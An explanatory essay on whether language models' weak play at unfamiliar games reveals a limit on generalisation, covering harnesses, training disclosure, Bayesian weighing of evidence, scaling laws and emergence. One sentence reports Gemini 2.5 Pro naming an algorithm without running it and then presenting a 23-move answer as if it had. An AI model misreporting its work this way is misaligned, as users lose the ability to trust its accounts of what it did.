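# Does failure to improve at games they were not trained on show a limit on generalisation in large language models?

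## What "not improving" and "a limit on generalisation" mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It learns its skills from examples during training. These models improved very quickly at mathematics and programming but stayed weak at many games for years. Some researchers think this weakness shows a limit on generalisation, the ability to apply what a model has learned from some cases to cases of a different kind. Others attribute it to the size of the models, how testers set up the games, or what companies chose to train the models on.

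People in this dispute often misunderstand each other because "failure to improve" and "limit" can each mean two things. Outsiders also can rarely check whether a model was trained on a given game.

### How a language model gets its skills

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. For text, the task is usually to predict the next piece. When the model predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. By the end, the model has taken in much of what people have written, including the rules of most well-known games and much advice on winning them. The text stops at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff, and pretraining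 teaches the model nothing about later events.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, each attempt earns a reward, and the weights shift towards whatever earned more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, distinguishes rewards that a second model estimates from human preferences and rewards that an ordinary program computes, for example by checking whether an answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. Computed rewards take little computation, are always consistent, and are harder for a model to exploit, but they only work for tasks whose results a program can check. Mathematics and code are such tasks, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists games beside them, with win or loss as the reward. A company that wanted a model to play a particular game well could therefore train it on that game much as it trains on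 code. If the model plays badly, one possible reason is that nobody trained it on that game.

A chess experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes both stages on a small scale. The researchers pretrained models on people's online games, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). For the later training they used 156,000 chess puzzles. In the reinforcement learning, a model earned a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 if any move was wrong. They then tested it on 1,480 other puzzles and made sure that no board position appeared in more than one of the three sets. Outsiders who test a commercial model can't ensure this, but the researchers could because they had built the models themselves.

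A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so from then on it can only learn from its context, the text in front of it. In a game, this includes the instructions, the rulebook, the moves so far and the model's own reasoning. A model can learn a lot this way. It can read a rule once and apply it fifty moves later, or drop a plan that has just failed. But the context has a maximum length, and in a long game the software has to replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Any details missing from the summary are lost unless the model wrote them down. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* that notes are the only way to keep specific information across compactions in EBR-bench, a test built on repeated play of one board game.

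The harness is the software that passes the model its observations, stores its memory and carries out its moves. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness can present the same position as a raw image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what changed since the last move. It can prompt the model for one move or a whole sequence, and it can let the model run code. Every game score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. If the model would have played better with another harness, the difference is an elicitation gap, and the low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

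### Two ways of failing to improve

Improvement can mean progress across releases, where later models score higher than earlier ones. It can also mean learning within a run, where a single model with fixed weights plays the same game repeatedly and its later attempts beat its earlier ones by more than luck would explain.

A model family can improve from one generation to the next without its models getting better with practice. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), newer models scored modestly higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher. None of them improved with practice. Practice did help in *LLM Skirmish*, a tournament in which language models write scripts that play matches against each other and may revise them between rounds. Over five rounds, four of the five models produced scripts with notably higher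 win rates than their early ones. This is learning within a run, and we can't infer from it whether the next generation of models will be better.

The two failures also need different remedies. A company can raise scores on a game by training its next model on it, but that model may still learn nothing from its own mistakes during play. High scores can also hide this failure to learn, because a model that plays nearly perfectly from the start has little room to improve.

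### The strong claim, the weak claim and a temporary shortfall

The strong claim about a limit on generalisation is that current kinds of language models cannot become good at unfamiliar tasks, however far companies scale them. The weak claim is that current training makes models good mainly at tasks similar to those in their training data, so each new field needs its own training.

Julian Togelius, a researcher on games and AI, and his colleagues come close to the strong claim. Their standard is that a system should learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises their paper, says that meeting this standard would likely take "entirely new architectures and learning paradigms". The word "likely" leaves a little room for the present kind of model to meet it.

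The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzle and game tests for AI, defends a claim closer to the weak one in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It holds that today's models can automate a field if the base model has enough knowledge of it and the field provides an exact check on answers. In other fields, they remain "bound to task-specific training". Models with this limit could still have enormous practical success, and the foundation treats it as widely accepted that AI agents will eventually transform most of the economy. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its July results that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", but added that focused training could plausibly improve their play and that companies had probably not made this a priority.

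The strong claim also needs a definition of "the present kind". Base models, which have had only pretraining, still do poorly on the foundation's first puzzle set, from 2019. The breakthrough on that set came with models that reason at length before they answer. A sceptic who said in 2023 that language models would never solve such puzzles was right about base models. Whether the sceptic was refuted depends on whether a reasoning model, which starts out as a base model, counts as the same kind of model.

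A failure may also reflect no limit at all, and disappear with the next general improvement in models. In mid-2026 the blogger derekjames reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that no model playing a home-made text adventure could reliably connect an action in one place with its effect somewhere else. derekjames judged that the models had reached their limit in this domain, and suspected that one cause was a lack of such examples in the training data. A couple of months later, by about August, *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* announced that the game had been solved. Anthropic's new model may not account for all of the improvement, because derekjames had been refining the harness since April and had added a tool for drawing maps. Epoch AI's July finding is also out of date, since Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names three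 later models as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of the same board game.

A low score is equally consistent with the strong claim, the weak claim and a temporary shortfall. Later scores help distinguish between them only if we know how the model was trained. Suppose a new model plays well. If nobody trained it on the game or anything closely like it, its success casts serious doubt on the strong claim and some doubt on the weak one. If the company trained it on close imitations of the game, its success supports the weak claim but doesn't affect the strong one, because the game is no longer an unfamiliar task.

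### What counts as an unfamiliar game

From here on, an unfamiliar game is one that a model was not specifically trained to play and that is rare in or absent from its training text. Testers can often make a fair guess about how common a game is in the text, but they mostly have to take the company's word on whether the model was trained to play it, and companies disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its models.

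Training on lookalikes is even harder to detect. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how developers could do this for its older puzzles. A model generates new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. They could repeat this for millions of puzzles, even if the official test puzzles stay secret. The foundation believes something like this happened, and offers one piece of evidence from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. The prompt included neither the name of the test nor the colour code, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that such puzzles were in the training data, but weak evidence that developers intended it, since public examples had been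 online for years. The foundation allows that the exposure may have been incidental.

Some games are more unfamiliar to a model than others, and chess is among the more familiar. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, which is strong club level. Testers can still use new positions, such as the 100 in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, which were generated by a program and appear in no other source. But a new chess position is much closer to what the model has trained on than a new game would be.

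Earthborne Rangers, the board game in EBR-bench, is probably further from what models saw in training. It is on sale and has a printed rulebook, so some text about it exists, but Epoch AI chose it for its obscurity and found little online that would help anyone play the test version well. Nobody outside the AI companies knows for certain whether their models were trained on text about the game.

If a game came out after a model's knowledge cutoff, we can be more confident that the model didn't see it in pretraining. Slay the Spire, a deck-building video game, is nearly ten years old, and models have plenty of knowledge of it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. But a sequel can share much with the original. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, ndwang had Anthropic's Claude play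 a character whose abilities come largely from the first game, and players had discussed strategy for them online for years. Claude had more trouble with the sequel's "doom" effect, which kills enemies at the end of their turn, so they attack once more before they die. It got this timing right on some occasions and wrong on others. Models with later cutoffs may also have been trained on strategy guides for the sequel.

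Games invented for the test and kept private are at the far end. *Starburst*, made by a hobbyist, was solved by one human player but not by the leading models of late 2024. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 110 are private. Its designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. For resemblance within the set, their rule of thumb was that two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This rule compares the test games only with each other, so their distance from the training data, which is what the dispute is about, remains a matter of judgement.

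Researchers call a task out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on, but they need to say in what respect, because even an invented game has familiar parts, such as walls, keys or things that fall. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, for example, the rules are words lying on the board, and the player changes them by pushing the words around. This is very unlike chess or cards, but the game came out in 2019 and written solutions are easy to find. The software company Quesma reported in summer 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had solved the levels it was given on every attempt. That may count as success outside the training distribution if the criterion is how strange the rules are, but not if it is whether the model could have read the solutions.

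### Why researchers use games, and what a score mixes together

Games suit this kind of research because a program can keep score and the designer controls the rules. An experimenter can remove one card or redraw one map without changing anything else, which is rarely possible with a real job. Playing another round also costs relatively little, though running a leading model through all of ARC-AGI-3 costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Games also require many different abilities. Togelius and his colleagues mention spatial reasoning, long-term planning, social intuition and learning by trial and error.

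A game can test many skills at once, which makes a single score hard to interpret. To win at Slay the Spire in Epoch AI's test, a model has to navigate a huge tree of decisions, click the right things on a screen and keep going for long stretches without help, as Mantell and Stewart point out. It may lose because it misread the screen, forgot a rule, lost a useful note during context compaction, planned too few moves ahead or stuck with a bad strategy. Each of these leads to a loss, but misreading the screen has little to do with generalisation.

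In one experiment, *DiG-bench* (2026) tried to remove perception as a factor by rebuilding five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of the coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on private games from the original test, cleared every level of all five. It took an average of 29 steps per level against 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal, at 24 and 23. The contrast with 0.4% overstates the role of perception, because the private games are harder than the public ones and the original scoring penalises wasted moves severely. The text versions may also require less reasoning than the originals, because some of the games' logic is spatial and could not be copied exactly.

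## The argument that uneven progress reveals a limit

People who infer a limit from weak play at games rarely write the steps out. They are roughly these:

1. If the general ability of language models had risen, their performance would have risen in all fields together.
2. Their performance rose steeply in mathematics and programming, which companies trained them for, but not in games that nobody trained them to play.
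3. So what rose was not general ability. It was a collection of separately trained skills.

This conclusion covers only what has happened so far. To reach the weak claim, we must also assume that current training will keep producing skill just as unevenly. The strong claim requires a much stronger assumption, that no amount of scaling would change this.

### What its advocates argue

The main idea is older than today's language models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how skilled it is at a task. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can raise it as high as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to many other things, whereas a chess program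 may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else. Chollet concluded that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

On this view, high scores in mathematics are weak evidence of generality, since companies may have achieved them by adding training data. Unfamiliar games look like a better test, but Chollet's definition also limits what a low score can show. The definition is based on efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, and a first attempt at a new game involves almost no experience of it. To measure efficiency, we would have to measure learning within a run. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about general AI, also warns that tests built on Chollet's definition may only measure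 aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

Julian Togelius and his colleagues apply a similar idea to video games. They predict "almost certain failure" when a language model plays a game it has not seen before, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. NYU Tandon explains that they regard programming as a kind of game too, with clear rules, well-defined goals and immediate feedback from tests. In their view, models have mastered programming through extensive training, so this is no more a sign of generality than a Go program's mastery of Go. They would test whether a system can learn the top 100 games on Steam, an online shop for computer games, or on the iOS App Store as quickly as a person can, without having trained on any of them.

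Kaj Sotala reached a similar view from everyday tasks. In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), he collected failures that surprised him, given what else the models could do. He asked five models for the shortest solution to a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three grid, and all five made illegal moves. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, when 15 are enough. Sotala also quotes another user's conversation in which OpenAI's o1 repeatedly lost at noughts and crosses to the same trick. In a story Sotala was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item in its pocket as if she were still wearing it.

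Sotala is certain that a little training would fix any one of these failures. He is troubled that all the models' other training had not already fixed them, since a schoolchild could do many of the tasks. He thinks models apply the nearest familiar pattern without accounting for how the situation differs. He finds a similar view in Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, which describes models as competent only at problems whose solutions are in the training data and at problems very close to those.

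In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that progress became piecemeal once companies had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model good at one programming language or one niche in finance, researchers may have to find or generate data for that field and then clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. People generalise to a far wider range of tasks than models do, after seeing far less text. Ng still expects progress to remain rapid, through piecemeal improvements and the limited generalisation that models do show. His view is close to the weak claim and doesn't support the strong one.

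The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is less sure that piecemeal training can go so far. His example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on a laboratory's slides. Each laboratory prepares slides differently, and building a separate training pipeline for each would not be worthwhile. Patel thinks most jobs consist of such tasks, and that no fixed set of trained skills could therefore automate even one job.

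### Would general ability raise every field together?

People's abilities don't transfer very well either. One commenter replying to Sotala recalls an informal conclusion of cognitive psychology that students who have been taught a puzzle often behave as if they had learned nothing when its names and appearance are changed. Another calls the research on transfer in schools "pretty dismal". A third objects that this may show only that schools teach badly. These are commenters' summaries, not studies, but they count against the first premise, under which most students would seem to have no general ability.

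A weakness in one skill can also hide an improvement in general ability. Suppose a model wins a game only if it reads the screen correctly and reasons well throughout. It has a 10% chance of reading the screen correctly and an independent 50% chance of reasoning well, so it wins 5% of its games. If its chance of reasoning well rises to 90%, it wins 9%. A tester who runs twenty games with each version would expect one win from the old model and about two from the new one, and could easily report no progress.

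Togelius and his colleagues themselves point out a difficulty with using commercial games. In a passage quoted by Popular Science, they write that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". Someone who opens a new game already has years of experience with doors, ladders and falling objects. Part of the human advantage is therefore prior experience, which Chollet wanted comparisons to account for. A commenter on Sotala's post suspects the same of the sliding puzzle, since people learn early that two things can't occupy the same place, while a model has had much less practice with space, at least as text drawings represent it.

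Conversely, a program can play many games and still lack other abilities. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes general game-playing programs, which are meant to be able to play any game once they receive its rules in a special description language. A similar program from 1992, Barney Pell's Metagamer, could play a family of chess-like games this way. Such programs are more general than a chess engine, but nobody would expect them to write an essay. Togelius's inference from new video games to the real world therefore needs more support than the variety of games.

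The word "general" is also ambiguous. In *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala suggests that language models are general in the sense that developers can train them to do an immensely wide range of tasks, but not in the sense that they can learn a wide range of things while running. If he is right, developers could train models to do more and more tasks for years while scores on unfamiliar games barely improved.

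The premise holds only in a weaker form, that a rise in general ability makes improvement at unfamiliar games more likely. Failure to improve at those games is therefore evidence against a rise in general ability, but it doesn't prove that there was none.

### Did the games stand still?

The second premise fairly described many games for several years, but it is flawed as support for the conclusion because mathematics and programming differ from most games in more than the amount of training. For instance, models receive mathematics and programming problems as text, whereas many video games use moving images and require thousands of actions in a row. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

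Researchers have also drawn broad conclusions from single games. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested chatbots on Zork, a text adventure from 1977, and concluded that their failure revealed "substantial limitations in current LLMs' reasoning abilities". It acknowledges that tests on comparable games are still needed to find out whether the problem is specific to text-based games.

The premise also depends on when it is assessed, because some weak spots outside mathematics and programming have improved a great deal. Models used to score about half as well as people on SimpleBench, a set of simple reasoning tasks, even when they could already do graduate-level mathematics. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026) reports that the first models had basically reached human level by March 2026, within about a year and a half. The essay warns that developers can optimise models for such tests in ways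 that don't generalise. The higher scores therefore count against the premise only to the extent that they came without targeted training.

### Other explanations of a flat score

Suppose the second premise holds for some period and some set of games. The conclusion still competes with at least four other explanations.

The models may have been too small or trained too briefly. Sotala wrote that he would change his mind if scaling again improved generalisation at its former rate, but he took GPT-4.5's disappointing performance as a sign that it would not. A commenter replied that nobody had produced a numerical estimate showing a slowdown. Sotala granted that he had no theoretical reason to expect a slowdown to last.

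There may be an elicitation gap, and Sotala's own puzzle is a good example. When he gave Claude the puzzle directly, it failed. When he first asked how one would solve such a puzzle in general, Claude described a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the same pieces and target, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution, with no change to its weights. Sotala reads this as a failure to apply knowledge without help. That is a real weakness, but a different one from being unable to solve the puzzle, and a line or two in the harness might remove it.

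NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game, is a larger example. In January 2026 a programmer tried several models with a hand-built harness, and they struggled. In September GPT-6 Astra won the game on its third attempt, using a harness it had written itself, as Kenny (2026) describes in *An LLM Beat NetHack*. The model and the harness had both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed. NetHack is also a familiar game, and the model was allowed to consult its source code. Still, the win shows that the January results did not mark a limit on what language models could do in NetHack.

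Weak perception or memory could also keep scores low, but they can't explain every failure. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models did clearly better than ordinary language models, but their success still fluctuated strongly between versions. A model that had learned the structure should have done about equally well on all of them. The problems are short, so weak long-term memory is unlikely to be the cause. These results are better evidence for a limit than failure at a video game, because the study's design rules out several other explanations.

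Finally, companies may not have trained their models for games because there was little money in it. This explanation overlaps with the weak claim, since targeted training would raise the scores if either were true. But if a lack of targeted training is only one obstacle among several, better general training could also raise the scores, whereas it would do little if the weak claim were true.

### What a flat score is worth

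Since all of these explanations predict a flat score to some degree, the useful question is how much more probable the score is if there is a limit than if there isn't. Take "limit" to mean the weak claim, and start with even odds, so that the probability of a limit is 0.5. Suppose that scores on unfamiliar games stay flat with probability 0.9 if there is a limit. If there is none, they may stay flat anyway because of a bad harness, poor perception or too little scale. Call the probability of that 0.6. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Bayes' rule then gives:

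P(limit | flat) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

Belief in the limit rises only from 0.50 to 0.60, because both sides more or less expected the flat score.

Now suppose that later models do much better, and that we know nobody trained them on these games or on close imitations. Let this have probability 0.05 if there is a limit and 0.4 if there is not:

P(limit | flat, then a rise) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.4) = 0.03 / 0.19 ≈ 0.16

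The rise is eight times as probable without a limit, so it is much stronger evidence against a limit than the flat score was for one. If the company had trained on the games, a rise would be about equally probable with or without a limit, and belief in a limit would stay near 0.60.

Readers can substitute their own numbers. If testers supply a good harness and check that the model can read the board, a flat score becomes less likely without a limit. If that probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the same flat score raises belief in a limit from 0.50 to about 0.82. So an experimenter who wants to support the limit should try to rule out other causes of failure.

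Adding more screen-based games provides less evidence of a limit than it seems to, because the results are not independent. A model that can't read the screen will fail ten such games for the same reason, so the tenth failure adds almost no evidence to the first. A single flat score multiplies the odds of a limit by 1.5. Ten flat scores would multiply them by about 58, and raise the probability above 0.98, if they were independent.

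### When later success counts

Sotala wrote that if future models succeeded at all of his examples, this would provide "zero evidence" of their ability to reach general intelligence, and he would not change his position at all. This appears to break the basic rule of probability that if failure is evidence for a claim, success must be evidence against it.

The rule holds because our belief before a result is in must equal the average of the beliefs we would hold after each possible result, weighted by the probability of each result. In the example above, the first scores had a 0.75 probability of staying flat, which raised belief to 0.60, and a 0.25 probability of rising, which would have lowered it to 0.20. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, which was our starting belief. So one result cannot raise belief if the other would leave it unchanged.

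Sotala's statement is nevertheless sound if developers patched the examples, because testing models before publication is a different experiment from testing them afterwards. He tested the models before publishing, when a failure was informative. Once the examples were public, companies could train on them, and he expected that they might do so as soon as they read the post. A model could then succeed whether or not it had a limit on generalisation, so success would not show which was true. A later failure on the published examples would also reveal little about generalisation, since it might only show that developers had not patched them.

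The reasoning fails when patching can't plausibly explain a success, and such successes appeared almost at once. A commenter gave the sliding puzzle to o1, a model older than the post, and it succeeded by writing and running a search program. Another got a correct 15-move answer from o4-mini-high on the day of its release, within about a day of the post. No company could have trained either model on Sotala's examples. These successes should have weakened his view a little, but not much, because sliding puzzles and search algorithms are common in training text and the models were using a standard tool. Other results supported his view. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, named the right algorithm but didn't run it, then reported a 23-move answer as if it had.

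In the discussion, Sotala restated his claim, saying that developers could train models to do everything on his list but that he expected the models to keep showing puzzling deficiencies at other important tasks. This prediction can be tested if somebody decides in advance how to choose the tasks. Otherwise a determined critic will nearly always find a failure. If a model succeeds at 99% of simple tasks, a critic who tries 200 of them has about an 87% chance of finding at least one failure, and a reader who sees only the failures can't tell this model from a much worse one. Choosing fresh tasks by a rule and reporting every result would let successes count as evidence as well as failures, contrary to the "zero evidence" remark.

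Sotala was more open to evidence than that remark suggests. He began with 70% confidence that his argument would also hold for models trained to reason at length. During the discussion he noticed himself thinking "let me consider this from an opposite angle", and realised that developers could teach models general reasoning steps like this one. He then lowered his confidence to at most 30%.

### The record of failed predictions

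In the same discussion, a commenter made a more general objection to Sotala that critics have repeatedly declared some failure of language models to be a basic incapacity, only for the next models to succeed a few months later. The commenter's own essay, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, had asked whether failures at planning, scheduling and new visual puzzles pointed to a fundamental limit. Then o1-preview did much better at blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and at a disguised version on which a memorised solution is less useful. In an edit at the top of the essay, the commenter now advises readers to update significantly towards the view that language models can reason generally.

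In his shortform feed, Sotala counts one of his own predictions about AI as falsified. About ten years earlier, he had suggested that abstract mathematics might take AI a particularly long time to master.

The record shows that flat scores are common even without a permanent cause, so the calculation above should use a higher probability of a flat score without a limit. If that probability is 0.8 instead of 0.6, a flat score raises belief in a limit only from 0.50 to about 0.53.

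Sotala replied that the opposite pattern also recurs. With every new model, people announce that high benchmark scores finally prove real reasoning, and then users run into the same kinds of mistake as before. He has a point, but neither he nor the commenter counted how often each pattern occurred. Gary Marcus, whom the commenter named as a source of endless failed predictions, can also lose particular bets and still defend his general thesis. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus traces to 1998 that thesis, which is that neural networks generalise within the distribution of their training data and tend to break down outside it. A model that masters a task once thought impossible refutes this only if the task was still outside that model's training distribution.

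The record is therefore strong evidence against predictions that language models will never do some particular thing, and the strong claim is a very broad prediction of this kind. The record bears less on the weak claim. If a company read about a failure and trained its model to overcome it, the record would gain another failed prediction, but this is also what we would expect if the weak claim were true.

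## Scaling and emergence as explanations of a flat score

Critics have often mistaken a flat score for a permanent limit, and the next models have then done much better. One theory of why this might keep happening is that a model can get steadily better at the small decisions that make up a game while its win rate stays close to zero, and that the win rate climbs quickly once those decisions are reliable enough.

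### How loss falls with scale

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's prediction error to the resources spent on training it. Researchers usually measure the error as loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A model that was certain and right has a loss of 0, and one that gave the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that average loss falls as a power of compute, the amount of calculation used in training:

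L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute, assuming the developers allocate it well, and C₀ is a constant. Some of the trends in the study held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But the exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on text from other sources, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher than on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, and the two losses fell together. This is some evidence that the benefits of scale extend beyond the training distribution. But books and encyclopaedias are still ordinary human writing, and a newly invented game differs much more from what the models were trained on.

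A more general form, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

No amount of compute brings the loss below the floor, L∞. Ordinary text has a floor because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A game position with one right move has no such uncertainty, so a floor there would be a limitation of the model. The strong claim is, in effect, that such floors exist for unfamiliar tasks and are too high for good play.

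### Why wins can stay near zero

Suppose a game requires 100 correct decisions in a row, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of winning is that probability raised to the power of 100. The last column below shows how that chance changes if the game allows up to three mistakes.

| Accuracy per decision | Wins if every decision must be right | Wins if three mistakes are allowed |
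|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 90% | over 99.9% |

In the strict game, a model that cuts its error rate from 10% to 5% has improved a lot, but a tester who runs twenty games will probably see no wins before or after the improvement. A further drop from 5% to 1% then looks like a breakthrough.

The scaling law is not evidence that this breakthrough is near. Raising the probability of a correct decision from 0.95 to 0.99 means cutting the loss per decision to about a fifth, from 0.051 to 0.010. If that loss fell with compute as slowly as Kaplan's average loss on text, this would take more than a hundred trillion times the compute. The loss per decision may well fall faster, since much of the loss on text comes from things nobody could predict, but anyone who expects scaling to raise a flat game score needs evidence that it does fall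 faster.

The example is also misleading because most games let players recover from some errors. As the last column shows, such games hide much less progress. Compounding is therefore a poor explanation for why a model never wins a game in which players can recover from several blunders.

Errors are not independent either. A model that plays 95% of its games perfectly and gets every decision wrong in the rest also has an accuracy of 0.95 per decision, and it wins 95% of the time. Another model with the same accuracy may get the same five of its 100 decisions wrong in every game because it has misunderstood a rule. It never wins, and only correcting those five would help, since the other 95 are already right.

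### Errors over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors build up in a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

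This supports the scaling explanation, because it shows that a model can have the correct procedure and still fail at a long task. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy per step matter more than they appear to. If errors are independent and any one of them ends the task, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 0.999 about 693, though a test made of short questions would barely separate the two.

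But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To test one possible reason, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not. A different kind of training fixed a problem that greater size had not, so even where later models succeed, scaling may not be the reason.

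METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks, which are closer to real work, and compares their success rates with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did. On this model, an AI that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are series of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the models of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

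A constant failure rate fit the data only approximately. It implies that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put them at between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curve of success rate against task length can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same shape.

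Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish random slips from failures specific to particular tasks. Suppose a model succeeds half the time overall. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, the model will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of the tasks. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, it will succeed twice in a row on half. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if runs were independent. Much of the failure was therefore specific to particular tasks. Testers could run the same check on games. A model that loses at a different point each time may only need to become more reliable, whereas one that always loses at the same point is probably missing something.

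### The dispute over emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and scores rose sharply only with the version that had 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

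One of their cases closely resembles the argument about games. The Word in Context test asks models to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame and proposed trying another architecture. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the proposed change, so the earlier failure came from a lack of scale rather than a fault in the design.

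Wei and colleagues warned that scores might never rise significantly on tasks far outside even a very large training set. They listed chess and challenging mathematics among the abstract reasoning tasks that no model could yet do better than chance. Models have since beaten chance at challenging mathematics, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers helped as well as scale.

Chess results from the same year show how hard it was to tell a limit from a slow start. Galactica, a language model for science, was pretrained on text that included 19,426 chess games, then asked to find checkmate in one move. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, succeeded 0.54% of the time, a version ten times larger 0.43%, and the largest, with 120 billion parameters, 3.03%. The largest model still failed 97% of the time despite being almost a thousand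 times larger than the smallest, which could indicate a limit, but its higher score could also be the start of a steep improvement with scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures: whether the answer exactly matched the target, and whether the model ranked the correct option first. When they counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's answers to four-digit additions, instead of marking each sum right or wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance.

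Winning a game is all-or-nothing, and testers often run only a few games, so a flat score could hide progress. But if the model is improving smoothly, a finer measure should already show it.

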